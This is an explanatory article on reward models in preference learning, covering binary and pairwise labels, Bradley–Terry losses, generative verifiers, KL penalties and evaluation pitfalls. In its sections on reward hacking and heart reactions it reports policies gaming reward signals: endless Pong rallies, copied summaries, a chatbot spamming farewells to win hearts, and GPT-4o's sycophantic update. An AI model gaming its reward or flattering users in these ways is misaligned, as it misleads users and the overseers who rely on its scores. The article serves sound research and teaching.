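# Binary, pairwise and generative reward models in preference learning

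## What reward models are and what labels they learn from

A reward model is trained to judge a language model's responses. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a judgment, usually a number. Developers use this judgment as a reward, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward.

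Developers use learned judges because nobody can write a short program to check most of what people want from a response, such as whether a summary is faithful or a piece of advice is sensible. People can judge these things, but far too slowly to score every response that a policy produces in training. So they label a sample, and developers train a reward model on the labels and use its scores in place of human judgments. Even in arithmetic, where a program can compare an answer with a key, a learned judge is useful when a user asks a new question that has no key.

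The method reached deep learning when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They used comparisons because people found these much easier to give consistently than absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models by having labellers choose the best of four texts. 60,000 such choices were enough to train a summariser on two million scored responses. A second line of work began in mathematics, where Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model on solutions marked correct or incorrect. They called it a verifier, a name many papers still use for reward models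 that judge correctness. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers that write out an analysis of a solution before answering yes or no. Reward models got little outside scrutiny for much of this period. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers had rarely released them or evaluated them rigorously.

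### One prompt, four responses

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408, and suppose that a policy gives these four responses.

| | Response | Binary label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 408. | correct |
| B | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408. | correct |
| C | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58 = 398. | incorrect |
| D | Let me think about this carefully, step by step. | incorrect |

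A binary label is a yes/no judgment of one response. Here it records correctness, but a user's thumbs up or thumbs down is also a binary label. A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Four responses make six pairs, and correctness settles four of them (A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D), but not A against B or C against D. The choice between A and B depends on whether the labeller wants a quick answer (A) or wants to see the working (B). Between C and D, one labeller may prefer C because its method is sound apart from a single slip, while another may prefer D because it says nothing false.

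Binary and pairwise labels therefore carry different information. The binary labels don't show whether B is better than A. A pairwise label of "C over D" ranks C above D but doesn't show that both are failures.

A critique is a written analysis that comes before a verdict. For response C, a critique might read: "Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 is valid, and 17 × 20 = 340 is right. But 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so the total should be 340 + 68 = 408. Is the answer correct? No." The critique shows where the error is, which neither kind of label does.

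### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Anyone who builds a reward model has to decide which labels to train it on, how many responses it reads at once, and whether it outputs a number or text. The literature often conflates these choices, partly because "pairwise" has two meanings. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek, uses the word for judges that read several responses and select one, as opposed to "pointwise" judges that score each response alone. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) makes the same distinction. Elsewhere, "pairwise" describes the training labels.

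The most common reward model, the Bradley–Terry reward model, learns from pairwise comparisons but scores each response separately (pointwise). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one on human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. During training, the model scored each summary separately, and the loss depended only on the difference between the two scores, following a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Once trained, the model took one post and one summary and returned a single number.

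In joint comparison, by contrast, the judge reads two responses side by side and picks the better one. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on learning from human feedback, reprints a well-known prompt that makes an ordinary language model do this by asking for a short explanation and then a verdict for assistant A, assistant B or a tie. Joint comparison doesn't require the judge to generate text, however. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that take in a pair of responses and output scores.

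A discriminative (or scalar) reward model produces a number in one forward pass (one run of the network over its input), without writing any text. A generative verifier gives its verdict as text, usually after a critique. Some models, which the DeepSeek paper calls semi-scalar, produce both a critique and a separate number. The two types overlap, because a verdict in words can still yield a graded score. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use the probability that their verifier assigns to the word "Yes".

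Most combinations have been tried:

| Labels in training | Responses read at once | Output | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | One | Number | Cobbe and colleagues' verifier |
| Binary | One | Critique, then yes or no | Zhang and colleagues' verifier |
| Pairwise | One | Number | Stiennon and colleagues' summary model |
| Pairwise | Two | Number | Pair classifiers in the survey by Zhong and colleagues |
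| None (prompting only) | Two | Explanation, then A, B or tie | The judge prompt in Lambert's chapter |

Developers can also convert correctness labels into preference pairs. A developer who has marked responses A and B correct and C and D incorrect can pair each correct response with each incorrect one and train a Bradley–Terry model on the four pairs. Lambert traces much of the confusion over terms to papers that did this and called the result an outcome reward model, a name that properly belongs to models trained on each response's correct/incorrect label independently. Preference pairs can't be converted into correctness labels in the same way, because a preference for B over A gives no reason to label A incorrect.

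A judge that only compares pairs cannot easily rate a single response. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons, although a knockout tournament needs only 99. A scalar model returns the same score every time it runs on the same input, so repeated runs add no information. A generative verifier can write several different critiques of the same response, and a developer can average the verdicts.

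### Selecting responses and training the policy

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy samples N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. With the four responses above, best-of-4 succeeds if either A or B scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem and found that choosing with a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until about 400 samples and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

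The other main use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big]$$

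Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score, which training increases. The reference model π_ref is normally the policy before RL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

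Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only its style.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives:

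$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. If β is large enough, this protects against errors in the reward model. In an invented example, the reference model gives B a probability of 0.5 and the empty reply D a probability of 0.001, but a faulty reward model scores B at 0.9 and D at 1.0. With β = 0.1, the score gap multiplies D's odds against B by e, about 2.7, and B is still about 184 times as likely as D. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and D becomes about 44 times as likely as B.

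The KL penalty does much less to suppress response C, because the reference model may well produce a fluent arithmetic mistake already, say with probability 0.2. If the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 1.0, even β = 0.1 leaves C slightly more likely than B. The penalty guards against high-scoring responses that the reference model rarely produces, so it offers little protection against plausible wrong answers.

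The responses that best-of-N selects also drift from the policy's ordinary distribution. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the distance as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.6 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.0 for n = 400, so each further unit of drift takes many more samples than the last.

Lambert reports that some recent recipes omit the penalty, including the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In his own group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, he reports, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the group dropped it from the final recipe. Reasoning recipes often take their reward from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to exploitation than learned ones. The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model.

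### Errors and reward hacking

A false positive is an incorrect response that the reward model accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. C is a false positive if the model accepts it, and A is a false negative if the model rejects it for showing no working. For a model that outputs a probability of correctness, "accepts" can mean that the response scores above a threshold such as 0.5. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural threshold, so errors appear in the ranking instead, such as when C scores higher than B.

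A reward model can be very confident that a wrong solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a word problem about streaming subscriptions, where the solution gets the price of a bundle wrong by overlooking the word "each". Their discriminative model gave the solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while their critique-writing verifier gave it 0.0015. They chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

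Labels can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues marked a solution correct whenever its final answer matched the key, and they note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They call these false positives too, but here the error is in the label, so a reward model that reproduces the label will repeat the error.

Optimising a policy against a reward model with such faults can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. If D scores well, a policy under training can learn to answer every sum with a promise to think. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start and none during training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which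 led to endless rallies. Labellers' judgements can also be at fault. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and the team suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In that case, even a reward model that predicted the labellers' choices perfectly could train the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

### Two meanings of "over-weighting incorrect responses"

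The worry that a system gives incorrect responses too much weight can mean either of two problems. One is over-crediting, in which the reward model scores incorrect responses too high. If response C gets 0.9 when it should get something near zero, both best-of-N and RL will favour it. One can detect this fault in the reward model without training a policy, by checking its scores against a fresh set of labelled responses.

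The other is over-weighting in the loss, in which incorrect or rejected responses dominate the update. This can happen even when every score is right. Suppose A and B get 1, C and D get 0, and the training objective pushes down the log-probability of C. Log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing C's probability, from one in a hundred to one in a million. The policy may still be no better at producing 408, because the probability taken from C can go to D or another wrong answer. A reward model's own training can have a similar imbalance if nearly all of its examples are incorrect. Zhang and colleagues always trained on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.

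Over-crediting makes C more likely than it should be, while over-weighting C in the loss devotes too much of the training to making it less likely. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse. For example, adding many more wrong answers like C to the training data could train a reward model to recognize them, but it would worsen the over-weighting in a policy objective that already gives wrong answers too much weight.

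## Training a scalar reward model on yes/no labels

A scalar reward model trained on binary labels is a classifier. Each training example has a prompt, a response and a label z, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training is the same whatever question the label answers, so the meaning of the score depends on that question.

In mathematics and programming, the label usually records whether the answer is right. A developer samples many solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final answers with a key or runs the code. Labels can also come from users' reactions, but most messages get no reaction, so the developer has to decide whether silence counts as a no. A person can also answer a question about one stated quality, such as whether a response is clear, or a language model can extract the answer from a person's written comments. Instead of reducing feedback to yes or no, *WildReward*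 (2026) keeps four ordered levels of user feedback, in which positive engagement, for example, ranks above correcting an error.

### The scalar head and the loss

Developers start from a pretrained language model, whose last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. They replace this layer with a scalar head. The head takes the state at the end of the response (a list of several thousand numbers), multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score r, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability:

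$$\sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\big[\, z \log \sigma(r) + (1 - z) \log(1 - \sigma(r)) \,\big]$$

If the label is yes, only the first term counts, and the loss is small when σ(r) is close to 1. If the label is no, only the second term counts, and the loss is small when σ(r) is close to 0. The derivative of log σ(r) is 1 − σ(r), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(r)) is −σ(r), so the gradient simplifies:

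$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = -z\,(1 - \sigma(r)) + (1 - z)\,\sigma(r) = \sigma(r) - z$$

Response C from the earlier example gives 17 × 24 as 398 and has the label 0. If the model scores it at 2, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient is 0.88, so training lowers the score strongly. Once the score has fallen to −2, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient only 0.12. The gradient can never exceed 1 in size, which limits the effect of one wrong label in a single step. But as the model learns to score a response correctly, the gradient from a right label shrinks, while the gradient from a wrong label stays large. When the model gives a correct response a probability of 0.99 and the label wrongly says no, the gradient is 0.99, compared with −0.01 if the label were right.

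### What the score means

If the model cannot distinguish between the responses in a group, it gives them all the same score r. When 70% of them are labelled yes, the average gradient with respect to r is σ(r) − 0.7, which is zero when σ(r) = 0.7. The loss therefore drives σ(r) towards the fraction of yes labels, so σ(r) estimates the probability that a similar response would be labelled yes.

Training on yes/no labels gives the score an absolute zero point, since r = 0 means even odds of a yes on any prompt. A developer can accept only responses with a predicted probability of yes above 0.9, or decline to answer when no candidate reaches 0.5. A pairwise loss doesn't fix a zero point because it depends only on score differences. But the predicted probabilities only hold for data like the training data. If the policy starts writing a new kind of response, or the developer changes the share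 of yes labels, a prediction of 0.9 may no longer mean a 90% chance of a yes.

The level of a score matters most when a developer filters a dataset that spans many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top-scoring 30%. The kept responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the rankings within each prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise comparisons, and two of those had the largest drops. Their scores evidently contained useful information about level even though the pairwise loss doesn't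 constrain it, so binary training isn't the only way to get scores that are useful across prompts.

### When the prompt predicts the label

The main weakness of binary training is that a model can greatly lower the loss by estimating how hard the question is and ignoring the response. For example, if the training data has two prompts with ten responses each, the model can give all ten responses to the easier prompt the same high score and all ten responses to the harder prompt the same low score.

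| Prompt | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Model's probability for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The average loss is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, compared with log 2 = 0.693 for a model that always predicts 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the model labels 18 of the 20 responses correctly (90%). But it gives correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt identical scores, so it ranks them no better than chance. Best-of-N with this model therefore picks a response at random, and in policy training the scores don't show which responses to a prompt should be reinforced.

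A model that also used the responses could reduce the loss to zero, so the training objective favours using them. But predicting from prompt difficulty alone achieves just over half of the possible reduction in loss, and estimating difficulty may be much easier to learn than finding an arithmetic error.

AUROC, a common summary statistic, also hides the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The table gives 100 such pairs. In 81 of them, a correct answer to the easy prompt scores higher than an incorrect answer to the hard one. In one pair, an incorrect answer to the easy prompt scores higher than a correct answer to the hard one. The 18 pairs within a prompt are ties. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, which looks excellent.

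Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a general formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same prompt, and any score that depends only on the prompt has a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5. In the example, λ is 0.18, but it can be far smaller in real datasets. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether a language model's token-level certainty predicts correct answers, and about 99% of its correct–incorrect pairs come from different questions, so λ is about 0.01. One certainty measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

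Bulut found that problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. He predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct from the success rate of other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the solution, and got an AUROC of 0.873. He also rebuilt a published type of classifier that reads a model's internal state four tokens into a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled but 0.496, close to chance, within problems. Four tokens contain little evidence about a solution, so a reward model that reads the whole solution should do better within problems.

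Even judges that read whole responses can agree with reference ratings much less within prompts than overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-scoring response captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 often gave two responses the same score. It was a prompted judge and had not been trained on binary labels for this task.

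To check whether a reward model can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones to the same prompt, a developer needs several responses to each prompt. For every prompt with both correct and incorrect responses, the developer computes the fraction of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct response scores higher, counting ties as half, then averages these fractions over prompts. If the dataset has only one response per prompt, the best remaining check is to train another classifier on the prompts alone and measure how much the reward model improves on it.

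Removing prompt-level information from training doesn't always improve a reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on helpfulness ratings, with and without a loss term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. Without the term, accuracy within prompts rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.761 for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the average rating of the responses it selected across prompts fell by 0.118 points. This drop matters to a developer who filters a dataset, but not to one who only picks the best of several responses to the same prompt.

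### Yes/no questions about a stated principle

A yes/no label doesn't record why the labeller liked a response, and neither do the good/bad labels that KTO uses to train a policy directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attach the reason to the label in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback). Their reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "clarity", and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. They preferred yes/no answers to a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4.

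The labels come from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three written comments on each response. The language model DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles that each comment touched on. For each principle, it had to quote the supporting words from the comment and then answer yes, no or partially to whether the response satisfied the principle. Without the quotations, the model often invented principles. The final labels exclude the 2.2% of principles whose quotation didn't match the comment, the 13.8% marked "partially", and all those about helpfulness in general.

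The last filter removed the most principles. It kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on the response had raised something similar, as judged by a model that measures similarity of meaning. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, or 33,000 after merging those that matched. Three volunteers then checked a random sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time. So perhaps one label in nine is wrong, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with each other.

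The scalar version starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, keeps its ordinary output layer, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". Its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which is essentially the score r above because the two probabilities add up to almost 1. The generative version starts from Qwen3-32B and reasons in writing before it answers. The team trained it with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Training took 512 node-hours, compared with 24 for the scalar version, and each judgment takes more than 10 seconds, compared with less than 0.1.

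They tested both on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, judged mostly by correctness. They also built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, on the same prompts and responses | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
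| Scalar, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Scalar, many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same, with "accuracy of information" as the only test principle | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Generative, many principles | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The scalar model beats the Bradley–Terry model on all three, but part of its lead comes from how the team ran the tests. They gave the scalar model a principle chosen for each category of question, while the Bradley–Terry model had no such guidance. For safety questions in RM-Bench, they used "safety compliance" when the right response was to refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was to answer, which reveals much of the answer. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which describes the category poorly. With one fixed principle, the lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 5.1 to 3.4 points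 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the lead is only 1.1 points on each, even with the chosen principles.

The generative version does worse on PrincipleBench than every scalar model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that its base model, already trained to reason about mathematics and code, gives too much weight to correctness when the question is about clarity or repetition.

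Wang and colleagues also used the generative version to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-32B. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when trained with the Bradley–Terry model. The two reward models differ both in their labels and in whether they reason in writing, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the yes/no principles contributed. Wang and colleagues argue that naming a principle should reduce reward hacking, but benchmark gains are only indirect evidence for that.

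Using log-odds as the reward also affects policy training. In a simulation, responses to which the reward model assigned a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 had over three times the average influence on a GRPO update, compared with 1.9 times when the reward was the probability. A confident mistake by the reward model would therefore affect the update more with log-odds.

### Heart reactions as labels

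User reactions are plentiful and cheap to collect, but the developer doesn't control what users mean by them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. They chose the heart partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They labelled every message without a heart 0. They replaced the output layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a classification head and trained the model with binary cross-entropy.

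Raising the share of hearts in the training data makes the model overestimate how likely a heart is in the live product. If the training mix and the live product differ only in that share, a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to about 0.9% there. The ranking of responses stays the same, but a threshold would need adjusting.

The model reached an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. This figure could partly reflect differences between prompts, because hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. In another test, the model scored the responses of ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried each version. This result is more convincing because the prompts were held fixed, so the differences in score must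 come from the responses. In a separate experiment on public data, binary labels came close to pairwise labels at ranking responses to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and varied the weight for hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

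| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The policy became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

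The problem came from the labels, because users often give a heart when they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. A reward model that links farewells to hearts predicts past conversations accurately, but those users had already decided to leave, and the policy can say goodbye without having satisfied the user. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones and tended to penalise justified refusals. Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the heart score limited the reward hacking. They suggest optimising the heart score only for responses that already score well on helpfulness, so that an out-of-place goodbye gets no reward.

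OpenAI had a related problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs reactions.

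## Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can't predict a pairwise label from the prompt's difficulty. Pairwise training therefore avoids the main weakness of binary training, but its scores have no fixed zero point.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The network and its score r are usually the same as in binary training, and only the loss differs. Bradley and Terry's model assigns every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Because a network's scores can be negative, developers set p = e^r. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, this gives

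$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Training maximises the probability of the labellers' choices, which is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\big(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

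Suppose a labeller prefers response B, which correctly gives 17 × 24 as 408, to response C, which gives 398. If the reward model scores B at 2 and C at 1, the gap of 1 implies a probability of 0.731 for the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.313, and gradient descent raises B's score and lowers C's, each with a weight of 0.269. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.313 and the weight 0.731. If B scored 4 points higher than C, the weight would be only 0.018.

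A training step can change the two scores by different amounts because the same network weights produce both. Sometimes both scores rise, with the preferred response's score rising more. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting. DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, uses the same loss but computes the scores from the policy's probabilities.

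### Scores without a zero point

If a model adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the constant cancels:

$$\big(r_w + c(x)\big) - \big(r_l + c(x)\big) = r_w - r_l$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as 102 and 101, or −5 and −6. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In the classical setting, with a fixed list of items, statisticians fix the constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. A reward model would need a separate constraint for every prompt, and even then a score of zero would only mean "average for this prompt".

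This invariance to the constant is useful when the prompt predicts the label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained classifiers to predict user reactions such as a thumbs up, and found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could lower its loss by recognising the kind of conversation. Doing so does not lower the Bradley–Terry loss, because both responses in a pair belong to the same conversation.

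A single score from a pairwise reward model has no fixed meaning. A developer can't choose an acceptance threshold from the loss alone, and the scores can't show that both responses are bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer for uses that need a probability. Fitting that layer would require responses with known yes/no labels, which pairwise training doesn't need. A layer that receives only the score also can't correct for an additive constant in the scores that varies between prompts.

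These constants aren't random in a trained network, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the scores of some pairwise models do carry information about quality across prompts. But that information can be misleading. Nie and colleagues wanted to train on the hardest prompts for their policy, and first selected those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so this selection over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. They switched to the prompts whose responses varied most in score, a measure that doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. However, their filter for fine-tuning data still kept a prompt's best response only if its score passed a fixed threshold, which leaves the filter exposed to the same problem.

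### Turning correctness labels into pairs

A developer can turn correctness labels into pairs by matching each correct response to a prompt with each incorrect one. A prompt with c correct responses out of k then yields c(k − c) pairs. Each correct response appears in k − c pairs, and each incorrect response appears in c.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Pairs | Pairs per correct response | Pairs per incorrect response |
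|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, so pairing balances the classes by giving each response in the rarer class more weight. For example, if the model starts by scoring all eight responses at 0 for the prompt with six correct ones, each pair has a weight of 0.5. Each of the two incorrect responses is then pushed down by a total of 3, and each of the six correct responses is pushed up by a total of 1. The upward and downward pushes cancel across the prompt, as they always do with pairwise training. Binary cross-entropy would push each response by 0.5, for a total of 3 upward and 1 downward, because it also raises the prompt's average score towards the 75% success rate.

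The extra weight also magnifies labelling errors. If one of the two responses labelled incorrect is actually correct, six of the twelve pairs are wrong, whereas binary training would have one wrong label in eight.

Prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect produce no pairs, so pairwise training can't use them, though binary training can. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, about 66% of groups of eight responses contain no mistake. The remaining prompts also count unequally, since a prompt with four correct responses out of eight produces 16 pairs and a prompt with one produces seven.

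OpenAI had a related problem when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on human rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, which yield 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted when they were shuffled into the dataset as if they were independent. OpenAI fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses, so that each prompt contributes one update. The same averaging works for pairs made from correctness labels. It gives each prompt equal weight but doesn't change the balance between correct and incorrect responses within a prompt.

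### Ties, margins and graded preferences

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so it cannot represent a labeller's judgment that two responses are equally good or that one is only slightly better. Developers often discard this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same, and dropped the pairs with the other two.

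The simplest way to keep the information is a soft label z between 0 and 1. With d for the gap between the first response's score and the second's, the loss becomes

$$L = -z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(-d)$$

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − z. A tie has z = 0.5, so the loss is lowest at a gap of zero and training pulls the two scores together. A label of 0.75 is best met by a gap of 1.10. With z = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows.

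Liu and colleagues propose defining z as the share of the population that would prefer the first response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Their argument for finer labels assumes that annotators' labels match the population's share on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Yes/no labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If annotators can also declare a tie, they could give 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. Both schemes average 0.8, and because the loss is linear in z, they have the same expected loss. But the variance of the label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Finer labels therefore tighten the bound on how much worse a model may do on new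 data.

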